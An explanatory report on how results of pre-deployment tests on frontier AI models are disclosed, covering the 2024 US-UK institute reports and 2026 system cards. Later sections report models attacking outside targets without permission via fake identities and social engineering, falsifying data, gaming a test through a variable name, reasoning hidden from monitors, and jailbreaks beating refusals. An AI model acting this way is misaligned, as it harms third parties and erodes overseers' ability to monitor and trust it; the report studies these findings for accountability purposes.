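# Who sees the results of pre-deployment tests on frontier AI models

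## Who can see a test result, and what a testing pledge asks

A pre-deployment test evaluates an AI model's abilities or safeguards before the developer releases the model to the public. Tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, often look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The testers give the model tasks like those an attacker would face, score what it does, and judge how much easier it would make an attack. If the developer has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, the testers may also try to get past the refusals.

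Developers do much of this testing themselves. According to *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, a November 2026 news report in Business Standard, OpenAI combines automated tests with expert reviews, and Google DeepMind also uses manual "red-teaming". In red-teaming, specialists try to break a model's safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questions.

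Developers also bring in outside evaluators, among them the non-profit METR and the research organisation Apollo Research. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside tests of frontier models have run through an API, a software connection that lets testers send requests and get answers without seeing the model's inner workings. Evaluators rarely get a model more than a few weeks before launch, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). Some evaluators get more access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give them access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, as ITPro reported in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those assessments mostly concern whether models behave as intended and whether monitoring works, and only marginally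 cover misuse by outsiders.

Governments also test models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) does so for the British state. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and took the name CAISSI in autumn 2026. In May 2026 NIST, the standards agency that housed the centre, announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to pre-deployment evaluations (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Under these agreements, developers may hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026).

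The records of a test consist of the tasks, the model's answers, the scores, and usually a written assessment for the developer. Some of this may reach the public in a system card (also called a model card), the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release. Several developers already give national institutes many more details than they publish, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). One test can therefore produce a short public account and a longer private one, so there is often no yes-or-no answer to whether the results were published.

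### The layers of a result

A test result has seven layers of information, and whoever holds it can disclose or withhold each one separately.

The most basic information about a test is that it took place. The next details are its date and the exact version of the model, which matters because a developer may continue training the model or change its safeguards after the testers have finished. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for model reports by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, includes both the version and the safeguards active during the test. Another detail is which areas were tested, such as cyber or biological misuse.

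The method and the testers' access make up one layer, since neither means much without the other. The method covers how many tasks the testers set, how they graded the answers and how hard they tried to draw out the model's full ability. Access ranges from "black-box", where testers see only inputs and outputs, to "white-box", where they can examine the model's internal numbers and architecture. This layer also includes whether the model's safeguards were on. A test with safeguards on measures roughly what an ordinary user could get out of the model, while a test with them off measures what the model could do for someone who had bypassed them. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of a test, adds the time, computing power and money available to the testers.

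Most people who ask for results mean the scores, but a score alone is easy to misread. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (July 2026) gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores to expect if the tester repeated the test with similar questions, is 74 to 89, so a rival model that scores 87 may be no better. Readers also need something to compare a score with, such as how human experts do on the same tasks.

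Judging risk from the scores is a separate layer, because two competent people can disagree about the same score. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, how long they allowed for interpreting results before deployment, and whether there was any notable disagreement. The last layer is whether the developer then added a safeguard, delayed or cancelled the release, or changed nothing.

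### Four disclosure levels

A disclosure level specifies who may see a given layer. There are four levels, ordered from most open to most closed.

At the public level, anyone can read the results, as with the reports that the UK and US institutes published jointly in 2024. Below that is the confidential filing, a report that a developer must give a regulator and that the public cannot read in full, though outsiders can learn from the law that it is due. A government-only result is one that state bodies hold, classified or not, with no public version, such as the results of classified tests in the United States. An undisclosed result is known only to the tester and the developer. If the tester is a state body, the result counts as government-only even if the tester never shares it with another department.

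The Canadian AI Safety Institute divides audiences slightly differently, into the public, "trusted actors" such as governments and oversight bodies, and developers. Its middle group includes both regulators and other state bodies. This report separates them because a regulator usually receives the developer's own account, whereas a testing institute has its own findings. "Government-only" can also mean more than one government. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026) lists ten members of an international network of institutes, including Australia and the United States. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) sorts what the two institutes hold into information to share with such partners, information to keep back, and information to weigh case by case.

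A hypothetical test shows how the layers of one result can end up at different levels. Suppose a company plans to release a model called Heron in June. In May, the state's testing institute gets access to Heron for nine days and gives it forty tasks, each of which requires breaking into a simulated company network. The test is held-out, meaning the institute keeps the tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them. The company supplies a version with the refusals removed. Heron completes 22 tasks, and the institute concludes that it would really help a moderately skilled attacker. The company adds a filter that blocks requests for attack code. A firm hired by the company finds a way around the filter, the company fixes it, and Heron goes on sale.

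| Layer | In the Heron test | Disclosure level |
|---|---|---|
| That the test took place | One sentence in the system card | Public |
| Date and model version | Nine days in May, on a version older than the one released | Regulator, in confidence |
| Areas tested | Cyber misuse | Public |
| Method and access | Forty held-out tasks, refusals removed | Government only |
| Scores | 22 of 40 | Government only |
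| Judgement of risk | Real help to a moderately skilled attacker | Regulator, in confidence |
| Changes afterwards | The filter, the way round it, the repair | Nobody outside the company and the hired firm |

Readers of the system card, the regulator and the institute could each truthfully say that they had seen results of the Heron test, though they have different information. Readers of the system card know that the institute tested Heron for cyber misuse, but not how Heron did. The regulator has the company's account of the risk without the score behind it. The institute has the score but doesn't know that the company's first repair failed.

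Real disclosures are divided in much the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed an earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, under which the company committed to publish summaries without the sensitive details, to notify a government body if a model needed stronger protections than its existing standard, and to give ordinary staff a version without the most sensitive passages. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, divided the information differently when it reported in 2026 on covert tests of four chatbots already on the market. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), the office named the four products but did not link them to the detailed findings, and it withheld the methods its investigators used to get past the safeguards.

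### How much the public gets

Disclosure levels sort information by who can see it. In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues drew up a four-step scale for how much information is made public. They designed it for embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a developer with access like an employee's, but it fits pre-deployment tests just as well.

At the lowest level of disclosure, the public learns nothing, not even that a review took place. At the next level, a statement confirms the review and names the developer, purpose and dates, but gives no findings. A summary report adds the scope, main findings, evaluators' access, limitations and recommendations, but not the evidence. A detailed report also includes the evidence, reasoning, methods, open questions and any terms of the engagement that restricted the evaluators.

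The steps correspond fairly well to the layers. A statement says that a test took place and when, though perhaps not which model version was tested. A summary usually also covers the areas tested, the testers' access and the judgement of risk, but only a detailed report reliably gives methods and scores. The Heron test is at the second step, or slightly below it, since the system card gave no dates.

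Redaction and exit clauses complicate the upper steps. Redaction is the removal of passages before others may read a report. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, they published a detailed report, but the terms let OpenAI redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement. An exit clause is a contract term that lets a developer block publication of the findings, though the purpose and dates of the engagement are still published. With such a clause, an engagement planned to produce a detailed report may end with only a bare statement.

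The scale measures only how much the public sees. The results of a test at the bottom step may be in a regulator's files, in a classified archive, or on one laptop at the developer's office. A proper description of a case therefore includes both who sees each layer and how much of it the public sees.

### The example pledge and the five questions

A testing pledge is a state's public promise that frontier models will be tested before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the statement from the summit at Bletchley Park, is a soft example. In it, governments recognised their "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations of their countries' frontier models take place, before and after deployment. They did not list any models or promise to test every one, and they planned to share outcomes with other countries only where they could do so safely.

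Real pledges vary so much in wording that it helps to compare every case with the same example pledge. The pledge is that a public body tests every frontier model for cyber and biological misuse before the state's companies release it. This is stricter than the Bletchley wording and easier to break. No state need have made this exact pledge.

Judging whether a state has kept its testing pledge requires knowing which models were tested, when, by whom, how thoroughly, and with what consequence. These questions resemble the headings in *Audit Cards*, which include the identity of the auditors, the scope of the test, and access and resources. Heron shows what it takes to answer each one.

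"When" refers to the order of testing and release. The institute tested Heron in May, before the company released it in June, but it tested an older version, and whether that counts depends on how much the company changed in between. "By whom" distinguishes the institute, which is a public body, from the hired firm, which is not. Who ran a test also affects how far to trust the result. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 100,000 published results on many kinds of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, leaving no second score to check it against.

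Judging "how thoroughly" a model was tested requires knowing the areas tested, the method, the testers' access and the scores. Heron fails the example pledge, however good the cyber test was, because nobody tested it for biological misuse. A reader of the system card could not be sure of that, because the card would look the same if the company had run such a test and not mentioned it.

The example pledge is only a promise to test, so a state could keep it while its companies ignored every finding. Asking "with what consequence" goes further than the pledge, but it is still worthwhile because most people who hear such a promise probably assume that a bad result would change something.

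The remaining question, which models were tested, is harder to answer because the pledge covers every frontier model. Each published test report confirms the pledge for only one model, and a single untested release breaks it. Suppose the state's companies release nine frontier models in a year and the institute publishes detailed reports on six. The institute may have tested the other three in secret, skipped them, or decided that they were not frontier models. Another detailed report on one of the six would not help show which of these happened.

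It would help to have a full list of the frontier models that the state's companies released, compiled independently of the test reports. An outsider could then check whether a public body had tested each model before release. If every model has a published test, the "which models" part of the pledge is settled; otherwise, the outsider at least knows which models to ask about. Without the list, "we tested six models" could mean all of them or a small minority.

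The pledge does not specify how capable a model must be to count as frontier, or whether an updated or slimmed-down version of a tested model counts as a new one, so whoever draws up the list has to decide. They also have to keep track of models that companies use internally for months before release, because the example pledge does not apply to those models until they are public.

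## The joint US–UK reports of 2024

In late 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and UK AISI published technical reports on their joint pre-deployment tests of two models. The first, at 47 pages, covers an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The second, at 34 pages, covers o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. Both give scores for many individual tasks, and no later government publication seems to match them for detail on a model tested before release. Even in these reports, the two governments withheld a lot.

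US AISI and UK AISI explain in the Sonnet report that each institute ran its own tests and that the two cooperated on methods and on interpreting the findings. Readers can therefore tell which government produced each score.

### How the institutes ran the tests

Both developers gave the institutes access for a limited period before release. Staff started with a practice set of tasks, read the records by hand to find faults that might have held the model back, and adjusted the instructions and software. Then they ran the full set. Some faults remained after the full run with o1, so staff went back to the practice tasks and ran everything again.

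In many of the tests the model worked as an agent, able to act on a computer as well as write text. The institute's software sent the model a description of the task and a record of the steps so far. The model proposed a command, and the software ran it on a sealed-off virtual computer and returned the output. This continued until the model finished or ran out of steps.

An attacker who can check whether an attempt worked can try again if it failed. For many tasks the institutes therefore used a measure called Pass@10, which counts a task as solved if the model succeeds in at least one of ten attempts. On the American cyber challenges, o1 scored 45% by this measure and 34.5% on an average attempt.

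The institutes expressed uncertainty as a standard error, a margin on either side of the average that should contain the true value about two times in three. This margin is about half as wide as the 95% confidence interval in the Canadian institute's example. On forty tasks, a score of 32.5% has a standard error of about 7.6 points. According to the Sonnet report, this error comes mostly from the choice of tasks and much less from randomness in the model's answers. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) add that the margins don't account for the possibility that a differently designed agent would have scored differently.

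The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with the version Anthropic released in June 2024 and with two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o, though not every test included all three. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Sonnet to the comparison models. They made these comparisons to see whether a new model added much to the capabilities already available. The comparison in the November report slightly favoured Sonnet because the institutes had tuned their agents mainly on the two Sonnet versions.

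### The scores

The table gives the main scores outside biology. The figure after ± is one standard error. Where a score has no ± figure, the institutes showed the standard error only on a chart.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public cyber challenges (Pass@10) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% ± 8.0 | 35% ± 7.6 |
| UK AISI: cyber tasks at "technical non-expert" level (Pass@10) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
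| UK AISI: cyber tasks at "apprentice" level (Pass@10) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US AISI: improving machine-learning models | 57% ± 7 | 46% ± 5 | 48% ± 4 | 49% ± 7 |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The American cyber test used Cybench, a public set of "capture the flag" challenges from professional competitions, in which entrants break into a system to find a hidden string of text. Sonnet's result matched the best comparison model's within the margin of error. o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved and three more, all in cryptography, though it solved one of those three in only one of ten attempts. No model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes.

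UK AISI set 47 challenges, 15 from a public competition and 32 that its staff and outside experts wrote privately. Expert reviewers graded them by the skill a person would need. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, and an "apprentice" has one to three years' experience in the field. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. That could mean some of the public tasks were in its training data, but the institute considered the numbers too small to be sure.

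UK AISI also examined how much human help Sonnet would need on three tasks it had failed. Staff gave hints, redirected the model, and in one case supplied the strategy and a skeleton of the code, but it still failed all three. This is better evidence of a limit on the model's abilities than the automated scores are, because it makes it less likely that Sonnet had failed only because it lacked a little help.

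The percentages obscure how few tasks were tested. UK AISI gave the upgraded Sonnet 36% at apprentice level in November and 46% in December. The first figure covers 14 tasks and the second 13, so the scores are consistent with five and six successes. The o1 report gives o1's apprentice score as 46%, level with Sonnet, in its summary, but as 36% in its results section. The shorter web summary, US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, also uses 36%, so the 46% is probably an error.

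The American test of machine-learning work has similar discrepancies. It scored an agent on how far it improved an existing program, from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best human result. The Sonnet report's summary gives the best comparison model 48%, but the detailed table gives it 46%. Either way, US AISI found no statistically significant gain over the June version. For o1, the institute listed nine tasks but published scores for eight, and the averages match the eight. None of this changes the overall finding that o1 was about level with the other models outside cryptography. Outsiders can find such discrepancies only because the institutes published task-by-task figures, and they have no way to check the results of most government tests.

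Only the American results on biology are public. US AISI tested the model on 1,166 questions from five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research. PhD-level experts had already answered the same questions, which gave the institute a human score for comparison. The model could use specialized programming tools for questions about DNA and protein sequences and about cloning (planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA).

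The upgraded Sonnet was weaker than the experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about equal on tables, and slightly better on sequences when it had the tools. o1 was weaker than the experts on everything except tables, and matched them on cloning only when US AISI asked each question twenty times and took the most frequent answer. When US AISI rewrote 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 had to produce an answer instead of choosing one, o1's scores generally fell. Many of the wrong answers were off by one, such as a length of 380 where the answer key had 379.

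These tests measure laboratory skill. In the Sonnet report, US AISI acknowledged that it had not tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons or its help with plainly dangerous work. For o1, the institute wrote that it was still uncertain how the model's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk. The published results therefore give at best a partial answer for the example pledge.

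### Safeguards

The institutes tested safeguards only on Sonnet. They sent it harmful requests, first plainly and then using mostly public methods for getting past its refusals. US AISI graded the answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (excellent help). When it asked plainly, 98% of the answers got a 1. With each of the four methods it reported in detail, at least half of the answers got a 4 or 5. UK AISI ran its own tests, partly with unpublished requests, and judged that the refusals would not reliably stop a determined person. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' public models.

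The finding covers only the refusals built into the model. The institutes did not assess safeguards outside the model, which a company can also use to guard against misuse. They also did not publish the methods themselves. Each institute listed the methods under labels it made up, so a reader can see how well each one worked without learning how to repeat it.

It is less clear how much access the institutes had. Complaints about this predate the joint reports. One forum poster inferred that UK AISI had received only the shallowest access to the June model, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reasoning that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. The Sonnet report says that US AISI had a non-public version of the upgraded model without the refusals. But the stated use of that version was to grade answers, because an ordinary model might have refused to read the worst of them. The institutes do not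 state whether they also ran the biology and cyber tests on it. If they used only the normal version, some failures may have been refusals, and the scores may understate what the model could do.

### What the institutes left out

The most obvious gap is UK AISI's biology work. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out on the day of publication that only the American biology results had appeared. The Sonnet report confirms that UK AISI had assessed the model in this area but was "not publishing its findings in this domain at this time". The o1 report has the same sentence, and neither report gives a reason.

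UK AISI may have left its biology results out of the joint reports for security reasons, since a detailed account of where a model helps with dangerous biology could itself be useful to an attacker. It could also have left them out because the tests were immature or the findings alarming. The omission for both models makes a standing practice more likely than a reaction to one bad result, but outsiders cannot confirm this. The findings do exist, and both developers received the institutes' initial findings before release, so the British biology results are probably known only to government and the developers.

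A less conspicuous omission is that the o1 report includes none of the opinions of the US government specialists who reviewed the cyber tests. US AISI had specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects US civilian networks, read records of the models' attempts at the cyber challenges. They gave opinions on how hard and realistic the challenges were and on o1's strengths and limits in real operations. These opinions may well have been the most informative part of the exercise, because scores on competition puzzles don't show how much a working attacker would gain, and the specialists were qualified to judge that.

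The institutes also declined to judge the risk themselves. Both reports warn against treating the results as an indication that a model is safe or suitable for release. In November US AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* described its findings as preliminary because of limited time and resources, as did the summary for o1. Neither report states how many days the testers had. For o1, UK AISI wrote that time constraints prevented it from assessing the upper limit of the model's abilities.

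So the public has the scores and most of the method for these two models, but hardly any official judgement of what the scores mean. The public judgement came from the developer. Anthropic had run its own tests for biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and the upgraded Sonnet stayed at AI Safety Level 2. TechRepublic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Can Control Your Computer* explained that this meant the model did not need stricter safety measures than it already had.

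### Publication after release

Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their report four weeks later, on 19 November. One passage of the report gives the release date as 10 October, apparently in error, since the model's version number ends in 20241022. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes' report followed 13 days later, on 18 December. Epoch AI's database entry *o1* dates the release to 17 December, which would make the gap one day.

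The public learned on release day that a test had taken place. Anthropic mentioned the joint testing in its announcement, and its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* named both institutes. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) also mentioned their evaluations but gave no results. For four weeks, Sonnet's users knew that two governments had tested the model but not that both had found its refusals easy to get past. Anthropic knew this because the institutes had shared their initial findings before the release.

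Neither report states whether Anthropic changed anything in response to the tests. The institutes had no stated pass mark, so no result would have required a change. Anthropic may have strengthened something between the test and the release, or judged that other protections were enough.

The results in the o1 report may also not apply to the released model. The institutes tested an early version without the full set of safeguards planned for release, and it made errors when using software tools and formatting its output. Staff worked around these errors but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher, and they made no claims about other versions. The released o1 may have been more capable than the version they tested, but the published scores don't show whether it was.

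### How people received the reports

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, highlighted two findings from the Sonnet report. With tools, the model could match or beat human experts at working with DNA sequences, and publicly available methods could overcome its refusals. The group argued that in any other industry a product that failed key safety tests would be recalled or delayed, but that neither had happened to Sonnet. It asked Congress to formally authorise US AISI, to give the institute and its work a basis in law.

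The argument about consequences is sound as far as it goes, since the reports do not mention any. The argument about danger overstates the evidence. Answering multiple-choice questions about sequences slightly better than an expert is a long way from designing a virus, and US AISI had acknowledged that it did not test weapons knowledge. Calling the safeguard result a failed test is also a stretch, because nobody had set a standard for passing. The institutes came closest to a reply in their disclaimer, where they warned against reading the results as a verdict on release. This addresses the charge that they approved a dangerous product, but not the complaint that nobody was responsible for giving a verdict.

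Critics of o1's testing focused on OpenAI's own system card and the gap between the model tested and the model released. The blogger Zvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that the company's data did not reflect the released model, and that o1's scores on its danger tests were too low to take seriously. He exempted the outside testers' reports from the first complaint. Another post, *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem*, blamed the same gap on the burden that testing puts on researchers. It argued that shaming companies achieves little, and that tests should be so easy to run that even sceptical staff would not find them a burden.

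That remedy would also help the institutes, which had only a short window to test whatever version the developer could provide. A government body that can run its tests quickly has a better chance of repeating them on the final version. The o1 report shows that the institutes were far from being able to do this in 2024, since staff spent part of their limited time fixing how the model used tools.

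### After 2024

The scores are now out of date. o1 ranked first of the 86 models that Epoch AI tracked when OpenAI released it, and it has since fallen to 117th of 240. A 2024 result on forty hacking puzzles doesn't show what current models can do, but it is still a good example of what a government can publish.

The two institutes went on testing but stopped publishing reports like these. According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), both received early access to its o3 model. The American institute tested cyber and biological abilities, and the British one tested those as well as chemical abilities, autonomy and an early version of the safeguards. OpenAI committed to reporting outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", which moved the choice of what to publish from the testers to the company. UK AISI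 kept publishing, sometimes with its American counterpart, while CAISI, the renamed American institute, published evaluations of Chinese models, first DeepSeek's in autumn 2025 and later Kimi K2. Access also became less certain. Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

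Of the five questions, the reports answer "which models" only for the upgraded Sonnet and o1, and they don't list the other frontier models of the time. The two institutes, both public bodies, tested pre-release versions of these models and published the results after release. The cyber testing was fairly thorough for a short exercise, but the published biology tests covered laboratory skills and left misuse largely unexamined. An outsider can therefore confirm the cyber half of the example pledge but only part of the biological half. The reports record no consequence of the tests.

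## Developers' system cards and the outside testers they quote

Once the two institutes stopped publishing full reports, system cards became the main public source on how new frontier models performed in testing. The developer decides what goes into a card and when to publish it. Some jurisdictions now require developers to report certain things, but developers still choose most of the tests and nearly all of the wording.

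According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI first wrote an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details it considers unsuitable for publication, such as information that could help an attacker. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group used that report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leaders then decided that the safeguards were good enough for a public launch. The card's chapter on safeguards summarizes the report, so the people who approved the release had a fuller account than anyone who has read only the card.

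Cards also change after release. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026, the day it released the model, and revised it three times that month. On 9 September it added a warning that finding no failures in its tests of the model's behaviour doesn't prove the model is reliable elsewhere. On 22 September it corrected some health scores after finding that it had set up the tests wrongly. It also added appendices for two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so a count of OpenAI's system cards would now miss two of the models it tested.

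Some revisions affect a promise. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 at first described a commitment about "all future models" more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Within days the company changed this to "all future frontier models" and explained that the new wording matched the original commitment. That may well be right, but anyone who had quoted the first version would have credited Anthropic with a broader promise. Both companies publish a log of their changes. Without one, an outsider would have to save a copy on release day to notice them.

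### What OpenAI scored in the Astra card

OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. A model can be rated High or, more seriously, Critical. OpenAI rated Astra below High for self-improvement, High for biology and chemistry, and Critical for cyber, making it the company's first model at that level. Astra's system card also covers many topics unrelated to these ratings, including health advice, factual errors and protections for users under 18.

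For biology, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI used four sets of laboratory questions to judge this. Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer, to give an upper limit on what the model might know.

| Test | Questions | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct | OpenAI's threshold |
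|---|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra was above the threshold on three of the four tests. On the test of practical knowledge, that conclusion depends entirely on the adjustment, because the model's unadjusted score was well below 80%. The adjustment is a cautious choice, and publishing both figures lets readers see its effect. Three of the thresholds are based on the performance of experts at the 80th percentile, which others could at least measure.

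The Critical level for biology is harder to judge. It covers models that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without a person. OpenAI had Astra make predictions about proteins and viruses, mostly from unpublished laboratory data, and the model missed the threshold on all four tests. On one, predicting how well variants of a virus would package genetic material, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI said it had difficulty setting thresholds for the other three and relied on internal discussion, a survey of 14 outside experts and, in one case, a statistical baseline. The finding that Astra is not Critical for biology therefore depends on methods and thresholds that the company chose and expects to change as it learns more.

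OpenAI also disclosed a flaw in a test it is retiring, which the scores alone would not have revealed. The model had to pick out the working proteins from groups of five without being told how many worked. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that each group had only one, because a variable in the test software had "single_true" in its name.

The cyber rating depends less on test scores. Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a public set of known flaws in the browser software that runs web pages' code, but OpenAI warned that the model may have seen such flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it recalled.

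The strongest evidence for the Critical rating is an exercise that OpenAI's own experts supervised. They gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system's core, told it to break in, and deliberately gave it no advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

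### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and the operating system, the configurations, and how the attacks worked, because the flaws might still be unpatched. This is a good reason, but without those details outsiders can't repeat the exercise that matters most for the rating.

Readers can compare OpenAI's own test with one by Irregular, a security company that OpenAI brought in. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in breaking into real software and hardware, against 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets (those with all their protections in place), and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems". Both results can be true because the targets were different and OpenAI's experts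 let the model work for many hours, but readers can't tell how hardened OpenAI's targets were compared with Irregular's.

The rating is fairly easy to believe because it created work for OpenAI. The company had to tighten its internal controls, paused some work until it complied, and at first gave only a limited set of organisations access to Astra's more advanced cyber abilities. An all-clear would deserve more suspicion, although a claim of exceptional hacking skill also advertises the product to security firms.

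There is less evidence for the safeguards. OpenAI reported that four private organisations had looked for jailbreaks, which are ways to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and that none had found one that met OpenAI's criteria. The company judged how serious a jailbreak was by how far it got past the rules and then by how much of its ability the model kept. It didn't name the four organisations, say how long they had, or describe any attempts that fell short of the criteria. Its own automated search found jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

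OpenAI also planned its biological safeguards around three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It kept these out of the card because they could be dangerous to publish, but showed them to some trusted outsiders for comment. The card therefore draws on public material, material shared with a few chosen readers, and material that has stayed inside the company.

### Outside testers in the Astra card

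Besides Irregular and the four unnamed organisations, OpenAI included results from SecureBio, Apollo Research, Gray Swan and UK AISI. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra's knowledge of biology with OpenAI's misuse filters off. The model scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test, excluding questions it refused. OpenAI reported 55.78% and 63.11% on what seems to be the same set of questions, so the test has three scores, depending on how refusals were treated and who ran it.

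A second score of this kind is useful because it is rare. According to Reuel and colleagues, when at least two organisations report the same measurement, their results differ by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. In reports on the same tests, outsiders gave 16.6% of the details needed to repeat a test, such as the model's settings, while developers gave none. These figures cover many kinds of benchmarks, most of them unrelated to dangerous abilities, but they are a reason to value any test in a card that someone else also ran.

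Apollo Research had three days to look for deception and sabotage, and could read Astra's reasoning on two of them. In one exercise Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and did so in 50.6% of samples at the highest setting. OpenAI's system card includes Apollo's conclusion that the low rates of bad behaviour were not substantial evidence either way, given the short testing time and how often Astra suspected a test.

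For its main contribution, UK AISI put Astra in a simulation of a difficult hacking test in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model attacked outside targets without permission. Its methods included creating fake identities and building trust with software developers so that they would accept malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it attacked such targets in 2 of 500 runs. UK AISI, which later published its own account of the test, cautioned that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in the real world.

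OpenAI gave this finding much less prominence than its own. In its *Safety overview* (2026), a one-page summary from release day, the company wrote that Astra was "stronger at respecting safety and security boundaries and staying within its authorized scope" than GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may be correct, but the overview doesn't mention UK AISI's result, which concerns the same behaviour. Someone who read only the overview would get a more favourable impression of Astra than someone who read the full card.

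The other British tests in the card assessed how easily the model could escape monitoring. UK AISI found that Astra could solve much harder mathematical problems than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. The institute did not have time to finish testing the model as an agent, and it made no claim about whether Astra would evade monitors.

Neither set of British tests measured how much Astra would help a person who wanted to misuse it, which matters for the example pledge. SecureBio and Irregular, neither of which is a public body, did measure this. OpenAI doesn't mention any test by the American government's centre in the chapters on Astra. Such a test may have taken place, but the card contains no evidence of it.

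### Anthropic's cards

Anthropic's 2026 cards have a similar structure. The company rates each model against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules on severe risks, and reports separately on how the model handles harmful requests. In its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model did not advance the company's "capability frontier". It rated the risk that the model would act against its developers' or users' intentions as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Readers can compare these verbal judgements from one model to the next, but "very low" isn't a quantity that anyone could measure again.

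In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Both statements can be true, but the judgment depends on where the company draws the line between significant help and crossing the threshold.

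In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model rarely refused harmless requests but sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than it should have, for example in conversations about reducing harm. It also found that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company adds safety instructions, than through the API without them. Because the same model can perform differently across products, readers need to know which one the testers used to interpret a safety score.

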